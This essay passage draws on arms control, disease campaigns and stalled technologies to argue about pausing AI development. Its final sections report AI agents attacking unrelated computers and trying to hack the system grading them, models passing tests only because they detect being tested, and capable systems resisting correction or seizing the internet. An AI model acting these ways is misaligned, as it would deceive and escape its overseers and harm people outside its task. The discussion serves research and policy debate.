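Western governments accepted these weak terms because they thought they were giving up little. Soviet leaders saw more military value in biology. Prominent Soviet scientists told them genetic engineering would open new possibilities, and many officials assumed the Americans had only pretended to stop. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that an American deception operation, which fed Moscow false reports about secret weapons work, may have strengthened that belief.

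The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The highest estimates put the whole programme's peak workforce at about 60,000. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but ordinary medicine uses the same kinds of laboratories and equipment.

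In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and confiscated hospital records. The United States publicly demanded an explanation in 1980 but could not prove its suspicions. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, at first found the Soviet story plausible. In 1992 and 1993 he led a team that interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Contaminated meat could not explain what the team found, which was that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the facility on a single day, and that animals had died in villages further along the same line.

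People who had worked in the wider programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it in detail. British and American leaders then confronted Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the United States still accuses it of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

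Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and its defensive research. The Baruch Plan had faced the same difficulty, which is worse in biology because a laboratory doing permitted research can look much like one developing weapons.

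The convention had limited success. The United States and Britain appear to have kept to it, and it helped make biological weapons disreputable. But the United States had ended its programme before the convention existed, so the convention changed little there.

### What the Nuclear Freeze campaign achieved

In 1980, as the Sverdlovsk accusations became public, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg called for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The two sides were now roughly equal, so neither would fall behind if both stopped. Her proposal became the Nuclear Freeze campaign. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters supported a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it.

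President Reagan opposed the freeze, saying it would preserve Soviet advantages and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate reductions. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding version in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it also voted to fund the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze. The campaign declined, and the superpowers never adopted its proposal.

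Historians disagree about the campaign's indirect effects. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, argues that public pressure led Reagan to soften his language and take negotiations seriously. J. Michael Hogan is much more sceptical and finds that the campaign's support was broad but shallow. Paul Lettow shows that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign began, which weakens the claim that protesters changed his mind. The timing also supports the sceptics, because the main agreement of the decade, the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, came well after the protests peaked and two years after Gorbachev took power.

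The case that campaigners made a difference is stronger for nuclear testing. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how Western and Soviet scientists encouraged Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium. In 1986 an American environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, the kind of access that governments had failed to negotiate for decades. Groups that had grown out of the Freeze later lobbied for the 1992 law that stopped American tests. The end of the Cold War made that law much easier to pass, but without organised supporters Congress might not have acted against the president's wishes. The Freeze campaign therefore probably helped achieve one part of its original demand, about a decade after making it.

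### When cheating pays

A simple calculation helps explain why some of these limits held. Let v be what a country gains from cheating undetected, p the chance that others detect it, and c the cost of being caught. Then:

expected gain from cheating = (1 − p) × v − p × c

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from successful cheating, a state benefits from cheating, on average, only when the chance of detection is below 20 percent. Good monitoring raises that chance. The gain from cheating is smaller when the banned activity has little military value or the state already has enough weapons or test data.

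| Limit | Chance of detecting a violation | Value of what countries gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958–61 | High in the air, low for small underground tests | High, since both sides were still developing new weapons | Ended openly after 34 months |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | High | Low, since tests could move underground | Members have kept to it |
| Halt to all tests since the 1990s | High except for very small tests | Low for experienced testers, high for newcomers | Three newcomers tested |
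| Biological Weapons Convention | Low | Low to the Americans, high to the Soviets | Large Soviet violation |

The Soviet biological weapons programme had all the conditions for cheating. Detection was unlikely, Soviet leaders valued the weapons, and even the deaths at Sverdlovsk brought no serious penalty. The programme also shows the danger of judging a weapon's military value from one side only. American officials were right that they could do without biological weapons, but wrong to assume that Soviet officials agreed.

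The calculation does not cover a country that openly resumes testing, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, and detection cannot prevent that. A country holds back only while it expects to lose more from a renewed race than it would gain from its own tests. That expectation has kept the experienced nuclear powers from testing for three decades, but it could change. China is expanding its arsenal, and a country developing new warheads has more to learn from tests than one maintaining old ones.

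## What separates the successes from the failures

Whether rivals can detect cheating explains a good deal about arms control, but not why Covid-19 has vaccines and HIV does not, so the table below compares the eight cases on several other features as well. Three cases have two rows each because each includes two efforts with very different results. "Alternatives" means other methods of solving the problem or, for a halt, other ways to get what the technology provided.

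| Case | Knowledge at the start | Test for success | Chances to try again | Who had to cooperate | Detecting cheating or hidden cases | Alternatives | Duration and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Basic physics, no bomb design | Clear, immediate | Many tests of parts | One government | Not relevant | Several ways to make the material | Solved in three years |
| Moon landing, 1961–69 | Physics, little of the equipment | Clear, immediate | Many test flights | One agency and its contractors | Not relevant | Several flight plans | Solved in eight years |
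| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Decades of relevant research | Clear within months | Many vaccines at once | Several companies and regulators | Not relevant | Several types of vaccine | Solved in eleven months |
| HIV vaccine, since 1984 | No natural recovery to imitate | Clear, but only after years | Nine main trials in 25 years | Many research groups | Not relevant | Preventive drugs | Unsolved after 42 years |
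| Smallpox, 1967–77 | A vaccine that worked | Clear within weeks | Many, outbreak by outbreak | Most governments | Fairly easy | None needed | Eradicated in under 11 years |
| Malaria, 1955–69 | A method that worked in some regions | Slow and incomplete | Few changes to a fixed plan | Dozens of governments | Hard | Older control methods | Abandoned after 14 years |
| CFCs, since 1987 | Good evidence of danger, few substitutes | Clear from air samples | Schedule revised every few years | Few producers, eventually all states | Possible, but slow | Many, mostly developed later | Most production ended by 2010 |
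| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Almost no data on the danger | Unclear | Rules relaxed as evidence came in | A few laboratories | Fairly easy | Weakened bacteria | Pause held for seven months |
| Nuclear power, since the 1970s | Working technology, disputed risk | Disputed | Some closures reversible | One country at a time | Very easy | Coal, gas, later renewables | Decades in some countries, no worldwide halt |
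| Nuclear tests, since 1958 | Known danger from fallout | Clear | Several agreements in turn | Three states, later about ten | Easy except for small tests | Underground tests, then simulations | First pause 34 months, later halt about 30 years |
| Biological weapons, since 1972 | Known danger, disputed military value | Unclear without inspections | Few, since talks on inspections failed | All member states | Hard | Nuclear weapons, for some | Large Soviet violation |

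Among efforts to solve a problem, fast feedback separates the successes from the failures better than a clear test does. An HIV vaccine trial gives as clear a result as a Covid-19 trial, but it takes years, so researchers have had few chances to adjust their approach. What people knew at the start mattered about as much. In every solved case, they had good reason to think a solution was possible before the main effort began, even if they lacked most of the equipment.

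Money and having a single organisation in charge, as NASA was, are popular explanations that fit the record less well. The malaria campaign failed despite costing about eight times as much as the smallpox campaign, and smallpox eradication succeeded even though it needed the cooperation of most of the world's governments.

The halts that lasted left people another way to get most of what they wanted. Manufacturers could replace CFCs, the older nuclear powers could simulate their warheads instead of testing them, and Germany could burn coal. Easy detection helped only where countries had agreed to stop. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station for long, but France and China had never agreed to stop building them.

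A table with eleven rows and seven columns can fit almost any theory, and hindsight affects its entries. If implosion had failed as the plutonium gun did, the physicists' knowledge in 1942 would now look much less adequate.

### Three rules for technical fixes

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. He thought that people often did not know how to solve such problems, and that some kinds of know-how advance much faster than others, whereas the usual explanations were a lack of money and political will. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts medicine, where people have learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases, with education, where they have made little progress in how they teach children.

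In *Nature* in December 2008, Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University proposed three rules for predicting when a technical fix will work. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system, whereas a reading method depends heavily on who uses it and how.
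2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, insurers and schools can then cooperate without first settling their other disagreements.
3. Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and scientists have been improving it since.

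If a problem does not meet these conditions, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to describe the research honestly, as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

The rules fit smallpox very well. They also help explain the malaria campaign's trouble, because DDT worked only if crews kept returning to every house for years. The atomic bomb is an exception, because it succeeded even though there was no bomb to improve in 1942. HIV is a more serious problem for the rules. Vaccines are Sarewitz and Nelson's main example of a technology that meets all three, so someone applying the rules in 1984 might well have predicted quick success for an HIV vaccine. But nobody can tell whether a vaccine will solve the problem of a particular disease until that vaccine exists. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the rules to screen technologies as one step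 in choosing between them, which is a more realistic use.

Sarewitz has since warned against generalising from vaccines. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he calls them "an exception, not an exemplar", because it is easy to see whether they work. A century of research has left much more doubt about masks, whose effect depends on the material, the fit and how close people stand. He also notes that hospitals seem to have reduced Covid-19 deaths before they had any major new treatment. Nurses and doctors learned from experience, for example by moving drip pumps into corridors so that they could watch more patients with less exposure to the virus. So useful progress is possible without a technical fix, though it is harder to plan.

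### Crash programmes as a model

Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, think the Manhattan Project is usually the wrong model for speeding up progress on climate change or disease, though people often call for a new one. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each aimed at one capability and could end once they achieved it. The government paid for all the research and was the customer. Clean energy has many customers, most of whom did not pay for the research, and it must compete with established industries that have powerful supporters.

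Those differences make a problem harder, but the CFC case suggests that governments can overcome some of them. In that case too, thousands of private companies were satisfied with the old chemicals and had to be persuaded to switch. The treaty gave them a deadline, which research funding could not have done.

The wider American research effort of the Second World War may be a better model than the atomic bomb project. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush ran. The office grew from eight people to 1,500 and pursued dozens of urgent problems at once, including radar, mass-produced penicillin and malaria drugs. The Manhattan Project grew out of its work.

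*Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) explains how the OSRD matched its methods to each problem. The OSRD chose priorities with the military, which would use the results. When a problem was important and very uncertain, it paid for several approaches in parallel. It concentrated radar research because the parts had to work together, but spread the search for malaria drugs among many laboratories because each could test different compounds. It also paid for factories before it knew whether a product would work, and sent scientists to the front to help soldiers use new equipment.

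By this standard, Operation Warp Speed was too narrow. It produced vaccines, but the United States had no similar programme for tests, treatments or making schools safer. Researchers duplicated one another's work on some questions and neglected others, and nobody had the job of sorting good evidence from bad. An agency like the OSRD might have helped, but Gross and Sampat doubt that the model would work as well when politics is divided and millions of people must apply the results. Tackling climate change would also need far more international coordination than the OSRD managed.

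An agency also cannot quickly create missing science. Bush's deputy, James Conant, said that research in a crisis has to use "the basic knowledge at hand". *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues) credits the programme with cutting a typical ten-year process to ten months. That comparison leaves out the earlier decades of work on mRNA and coronavirus spike proteins. The paper also discusses calls to use the model to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, where much less of the groundwork exists.

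### How often ordinary projects succeed

We cannot infer from famous crash programmes how often projects in general meet their goals. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has built the largest database on the subject. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) reports that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and only 0.5 percent do both and deliver the expected benefits. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives almost the same shares, 50, 8 and 0.5 percent, from a larger dataset kept by Flyvbjerg's co-author Alexander Budzier.

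*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) describes a sample of 2,062 bridges, dams, railways and other public works in 104 countries. The sample includes every project of eight types for which the researchers could get reliable figures. Only 327 projects had figures for both costs and benefits, and 0.5 percent of 327 is fewer than two. Unless the full database is much more complete, its most quoted figure, the 0.5 percent success rate, rests on very few successes.

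"Benefits" also has a narrow meaning. The researchers usually measure how many people use a project in its first year, as Välilä (2024) explains in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*. A railway with disappointing traffic that year counts as a failure even if passengers come later. Välilä's simulations show that projects can miss their forecasts badly and still leave society better off. The database is also not freely accessible, so outsiders cannot easily recalculate the shares.

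Flyvbjerg and Bester think the true record is even worse, because badly run projects often do not release their data. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), which covers 5,392 computing projects, has a similar problem. Companies that track their performance may be more willing to share their data, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

Other researchers dispute Flyvbjerg's explanation for the overruns. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) rejects the method and conclusions of a 2002 paper in which he and two colleagues blamed over-optimism and deliberate deception. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, which criticises inconsistent baselines and the removal of extreme cases from data.

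The 0.5 percent figure is too pessimistic for emergency research in one respect, because it treats any project that finishes late or over budget as a failure. By that standard even the smallpox campaign failed, since it did both. Governments in an emergency may also overspend deliberately to save time. But the figure is too optimistic in another respect, because it includes projects such as bridges, which builders already know are possible, and excludes unfinished work such as the four decades of HIV vaccine research.

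Budzier finds that the most successful projects spend 20 to 30 percent of their total cost on planning, while most spend 3 to 5 percent. Groves took almost the opposite approach to his uranium plants, but he could afford expensive corrections that most project managers cannot. Budzier also finds that costs are most likely to get out of control when a team insists that its project is unique. He runs a firm that advises on large projects, so he has an interest in saying this, but the finding is still a good reason not to dismiss base rates just because a problem is urgent.

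### Collingridge's dilemma

People who want to halt a technology also have to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*), and that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

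*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why this happens. A new technology's form is still changing, and its effects appear only as companies build it, sell it and expand production. By then, the technology may be part of "the whole economics and social fabric", as Collingridge put it (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

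Genetic engineering fits the early half of the dilemma. Biologists could pause it easily in 1974 because there was no industry yet, but they had almost no data on the danger. Germany's nuclear phase-out fits the later half, since the government had to compensate companies and replace a large source of electricity.

CFCs fit the dilemma less well. Molina and Rowland predicted the damage before anyone had measured it, so people can sometimes foresee a technology's harm. Governments also ended most production even though CFCs had already spread through several industries. The dilemma is best understood as a warning that technologies get harder to control as they spread, some much faster than others.

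Collingridge advised favoring technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. The Montreal Protocol's adjustable schedule and the containment levels agreed at Asilomar both worked this way, so nobody had to predict the danger exactly at the start.

### Geoengineering, where opponents deterred the research

Restraint can also come so early that it prevents people from learning whether it was necessary. The clearest example in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate. In the best-known method, aircraft would spray sulphur compounds into the stratosphere to form a thin haze, which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space.

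Volcanoes have shown that such a haze cools the planet. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler for a year or so. But the particles fall out within a couple of years, so somebody would have to keep adding more, and stopping would make temperatures rise quickly. The haze could also damage ozone and change rainfall, and it would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic.

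AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, the benefit would be 100 times the cost. The estimate assumes that the technology would work roughly as hoped, which researchers would need to test.

AI Impacts dates the idea of geoengineering to 1974. For the next three decades most climate scientists avoided it, partly because they feared that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, published an essay calling for research on it. The number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years. The taboo had depended on a small community, so one prestigious member could do much to end it.

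Outdoor experiments remained much harder. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon through a one-kilometre hose, after protests and a patent dispute. A Harvard team later hoped to release a small amount of mineral dust in the stratosphere. Its first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have tested only the equipment. The Swedish Space Corporation called it off after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

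Policies then moved in opposite directions. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. That year Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to change the weather or climate, following a ban in Tennessee in 2024.

AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has used geoengineering on a large scale. The haze would cool the planet within months or a few years, and the harm from warming is not yet very high, so governments can wait. The lack of research is more striking. Opponents argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that evidence is missing largely because they have opposed the research. The case is good evidence that scientists and campaigners can deter research nobody urgently needs, but much weaker evidence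 that they could stop a government facing a deadly heatwave every summer.

### What AI Impacts concluded from its cases

AI Impacts concludes from geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials that social norms can hold back valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists seem to have the most influence while a field is new, because politicians and the public rely on them to define what is acceptable. Norms vary between countries, but scientific communities cross borders, so they may have influence that a national law lacks.

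Regulators are also cautious because the public blames them when they approve something harmful but rarely notices when they block something useful. This helps explain why review boards resisted challenge trials during a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day.

Accidents may strengthen these norms for decades. AI Impacts could not tell how much events such as Fukushima cause opposition and how much they give existing opponents a memorable example. The American reactor cancellations before Three Mile Island suggest that both happen.

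Limits on using a technology can also slow its development, because companies get less practice at making it cheap and safe. A halt may then last partly because the technology remains unattractive, which makes it harder to tell who is still giving up something they want. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the main reason to doubt its own cases. In geoengineering, for example, no company could charge the whole world for a cooler climate, so companies may have had little profit to give up.

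### The missing cases

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, considers a much wider range of possible cases of restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up, American weather control in the Vietnam War, and a Soviet computer network called OGAS. Another is a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed but nobody built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

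Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while unbuilt technologies get little attention. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when its backers stopped because of the risk.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit restraint when a technology stalled for other reasons. Some of Maas's examples of delay involved no restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody thought of it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were extremely expensive as well as dangerous. Maas also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off copper needles in orbit, but the United States did launch the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. AI Impacts' list of possible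 cases includes airships, which lost most of their market to aeroplanes.

One of Maas's examples could also count as a failed crash programme. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. People who want another crash programme usually cite the bomb and the Moon landing. They rarely mention projects like DARPA's, or the "war on cancer", which campaigners compared to the Manhattan Project 50 years ago.

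A longer list of halted technologies would not solve this problem, because the base rate also depends on how many technologies people seriously considered. Fifty genuine cases of restraint would be half of 100 such technologies, but only 1 percent of 5,000. To find the base rate, researchers would have to start with every technology that people seriously considered at a given date, then track which ones they built and which they gave up.

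Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to such a sample. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 that states undertook or considered. Ten states are known or believed to have built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons, so about 70 percent of the programmes never produced one. Many of the states that stopped had only explored the idea, and some relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, so the figure overstates how often a government resisted a strong temptation. The other 30 percent included both superpowers, which built tens of thousands of warheads.

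## What the record implies for pausing AI

People met hard deadlines mostly when they could learn quickly whether an approach was working. Alignment researchers can test many ideas on current models within days, but they cannot safely test a superintelligence. Halts lasted mostly when people had another way to get what they wanted, and a country that gives up advanced AI has no obvious substitute for it. The record is therefore more encouraging about progress on alignment than about holding AI back for decades.

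### Whether alignment allows a second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that people cannot solve alignment by trial and error. Yudkowsky writes that we have to "get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try" (quoted in Nora Belrose, *AI pause will likely backfire*, 2023). People can switch off a weak system that misbehaves, but a system much more capable than its makers could resist correction. Soares compares the task to launching a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair once it has left. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so powerful that humanity could not recover from a failure.

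Belrose, who then worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open AI models, replied that this danger depends on a sudden jump in ability. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can find its faults while they can still correct them, and can use tested systems to help align the next one. Belrose also argued that researchers can read and change all of a model's weights, the numbers inside it, which nobody can do with a brain. During training, an algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight to improve the model's behaviour. Scher and colleagues answered that these models remain "effectively opaque", because researchers cannot tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice.

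A problem can be solvable even if there is only one critical attempt. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after NASA had rehearsed almost every part of the journey. The rehearsals worked because they closely resembled the real mission. By contrast, Los Alamos designed its plutonium gun using tiny samples from cyclotrons, but plutonium from reactors behaved differently. Similarly, a vaccine that protected monkeys failed to protect people from HIV.

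Los Alamos discovered its mistake in time because physicists could safely measure the new plutonium before building a bomb with it. Alignment researchers similarly need a system advanced enough to reveal the flaws in their methods but too weak to do irreparable harm. Gradual progress would give them many such systems, but rapid recursive self-improvement might leave them very little time to study any of them.

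### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest

AI may also do much of the alignment research. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. The same month the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, with a system that found the proof on the third day of a run.

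A computer can check such proofs. Alpöge released his in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody has a comparable check for whether a model will behave well in a situation it has never encountered. A model may behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested.

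In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases similar to those in a misbehaviour test. This improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better and reduced the model's misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Even so, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

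The proofs are good evidence that AI can help with any part of alignment that people can state precisely and check. They are much weaker evidence about the rest, where researchers might have to trust the judgement of systems whose alignment is in doubt. Because results there are hard to check, alignment looks more like the search for an HIV vaccine, where no blood test reliably predicts protection, than the smallpox campaign, where a child could recognise a case.

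### What researchers would do with the time

In an online debate in September 2023, Belrose used history to argue against a pause. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. Belrose treated those years as a kind of pause, in which researchers wrote theory, ran toy experiments and learned little. MIRI, then the leading centre for theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected research to stagnate again if a pause left researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4.

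The comparison is imperfect, because alignment was a tiny field before 2020 and might have progressed slowly even with better models. Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. That optimism now looks mistaken. In an incident Amodei describes, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, and compares studying the alignment risks of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models are much more revealing, and he thinks the danger is now close. In September 2026 he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

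Amodei (2026) still wants to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because Amodei believes people can build it safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and is preparing to go public, so he has a strong financial interest in avoiding a halt.

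Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades. They admit that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they do not expect developers to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence.

A halt that long also needs a plan for how to use the time. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use it to enhance human intelligence until people are smart enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to invent the enhancements and the enhanced people would then have to solve alignment. Those people might also seek power. Carlsmith would rather spend the time on alignment research, with AI doing much of it.

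Past pauses were most useful when they stopped a dangerous step and let other work continue. After the Apollo fire, NASA grounded its astronauts for 21 months but kept flying rockets without crews, and its engineers knew what they had to fix. The biologists who paused experiments in 1974 agreed on precautions within seven months, but learned how small the danger was only after they resumed their work. The three-year American pause in funding for dangerous virus research stopped many projects, and scientists still disagreed about the risk when it ended.

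Carlsmith's preferred approach fits this record better than a single long halt does. He would require developers to meet a safety standard before each new stage of development, so that restrictions could be tightened or loosened as evidence came in. But if MIRI is right that the decisive evidence will come too late, developers could be allowed to start a stage that should have been blocked.

Belrose also quantified the danger of a sudden advance once a pause ends. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. After a pause that limited only software, developers could use all the new hardware at once. Similarly, when the Soviet Union left the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. Lifting limits gradually would reduce the danger, though Belrose doubted that politicians would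 do it well.

### Whether a long pause needs a police state

Jeffrey Heninger uses the history of nuclear power to argue that governments can stop a technology without transforming society. He says ordinary regulators made reactors so expensive that Americans built almost no new ones for 45 years after 1978, while other industries kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have expected a nuclear war or an economic collapse. Heninger doubts that banned AI research would move abroad, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and companies that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. He also thinks preventing an invention is easier than stopping people from copying it.

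The nuclear case supports only part of this argument. The United States stopped building reactors without becoming a police state, but France, South Korea and China still built them. Weak demand and high interest rates also caused much of what Heninger attributes to regulators. Investors in AI have been far more eager than American utilities were in the late 1970s.

A pause might last too long. Germany's 2011 suspension of reactor extensions was meant to last three months, but a permanent phase-out followed. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, had a similar worry about AI. In 2023 he gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought that keeping them in place for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because cheaper chips and better algorithms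 would eventually let many more people train dangerous systems, and governments would have to police the exchange of ordinary research ideas. He noted that governments cannot even eliminate tax havens, and that a country could gain much more from AI than from low taxes.

Belrose shared this fear, and in the discussion after the essay put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked, and the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent. On those figures, a global pause is clearly not worth the risk. It could be worth it for someone who thinks misalignment is much more dangerous, or that inspectors could enforce a pause without a world government. Barnett accepted that even a police state might be worth it if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

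The halt to nuclear tests has mostly held for three decades with monitoring stations and national self-interest, which is evidence that halting a dangerous technology doesn't require a world government. But a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so it is easier to detect than a few researchers improving an algorithm in an office.

### Profits, copying and chips

A utility that gave up a reactor could burn gas instead, but no other technology seems likely to match the economic and military gains expected from advanced AI. The most plausible substitute is less dangerous AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes "tool AI", which would not combine high capability with both generality and autonomy. Carlsmith thinks such tools could provide many of the benefits but suspects people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes. If these tools worked well enough, they could make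 an AI pause easier, just as new refrigerants made it easier to ban CFCs.

A finished model is also software, so a thief or a developer can copy it, whereas every new reactor needs its own concrete and steel. A pause would therefore have to begin before anyone trained a dangerous model, or developers would have to guard the weights extremely well.

Training is much easier to control, because it needs thousands of specialised chips. Carlsmith notes that the supply depends on a few companies, including TSMC, which makes the chips in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch company that supplies essential machines. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would use this bottleneck. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform.

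| Activity | Rule in the proposed agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at typical speeds, would need roughly two to five years to reach the prohibited amount of computing. The agreement's limit is strict enough that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would have exceeded it about fourfold.

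Research on algorithms is harder to control than chips. The agreement would also restrict this research, relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. Carlsmith compares this difficulty to that of enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, whose lack of inspections helped the Soviet Union hide a huge weapons programme. A secret AI project would still need chips, which makes it easier to find than a secret biological weapons laboratory, but each improvement in algorithms would reduce the number it needs.

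Inspections could also reveal secrets to a rival, as they would have under the Baruch Plan. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would show its designs to officials who might report to China.

### When racing and waiting are each stable

Two rivals are more likely to keep to a pause if each prefers waiting together to racing. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country finishes first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country's best choice also depends on how it values the futures in which people survive. Suppose it values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 50, one they share at 75, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that its rival sees the situation the same way, and that each is equally likely to finish first if both race.

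The expected value of each outcome is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future that follows. If both race, for example, the country's expected value is ½ × 0.5 × 100 from finishing first plus ½ × 0.4 × 50 from finishing second, or 35 in total.

| | Rival races | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Country races | 35 | 50 |
| Country waits | 20 | 67.5 |

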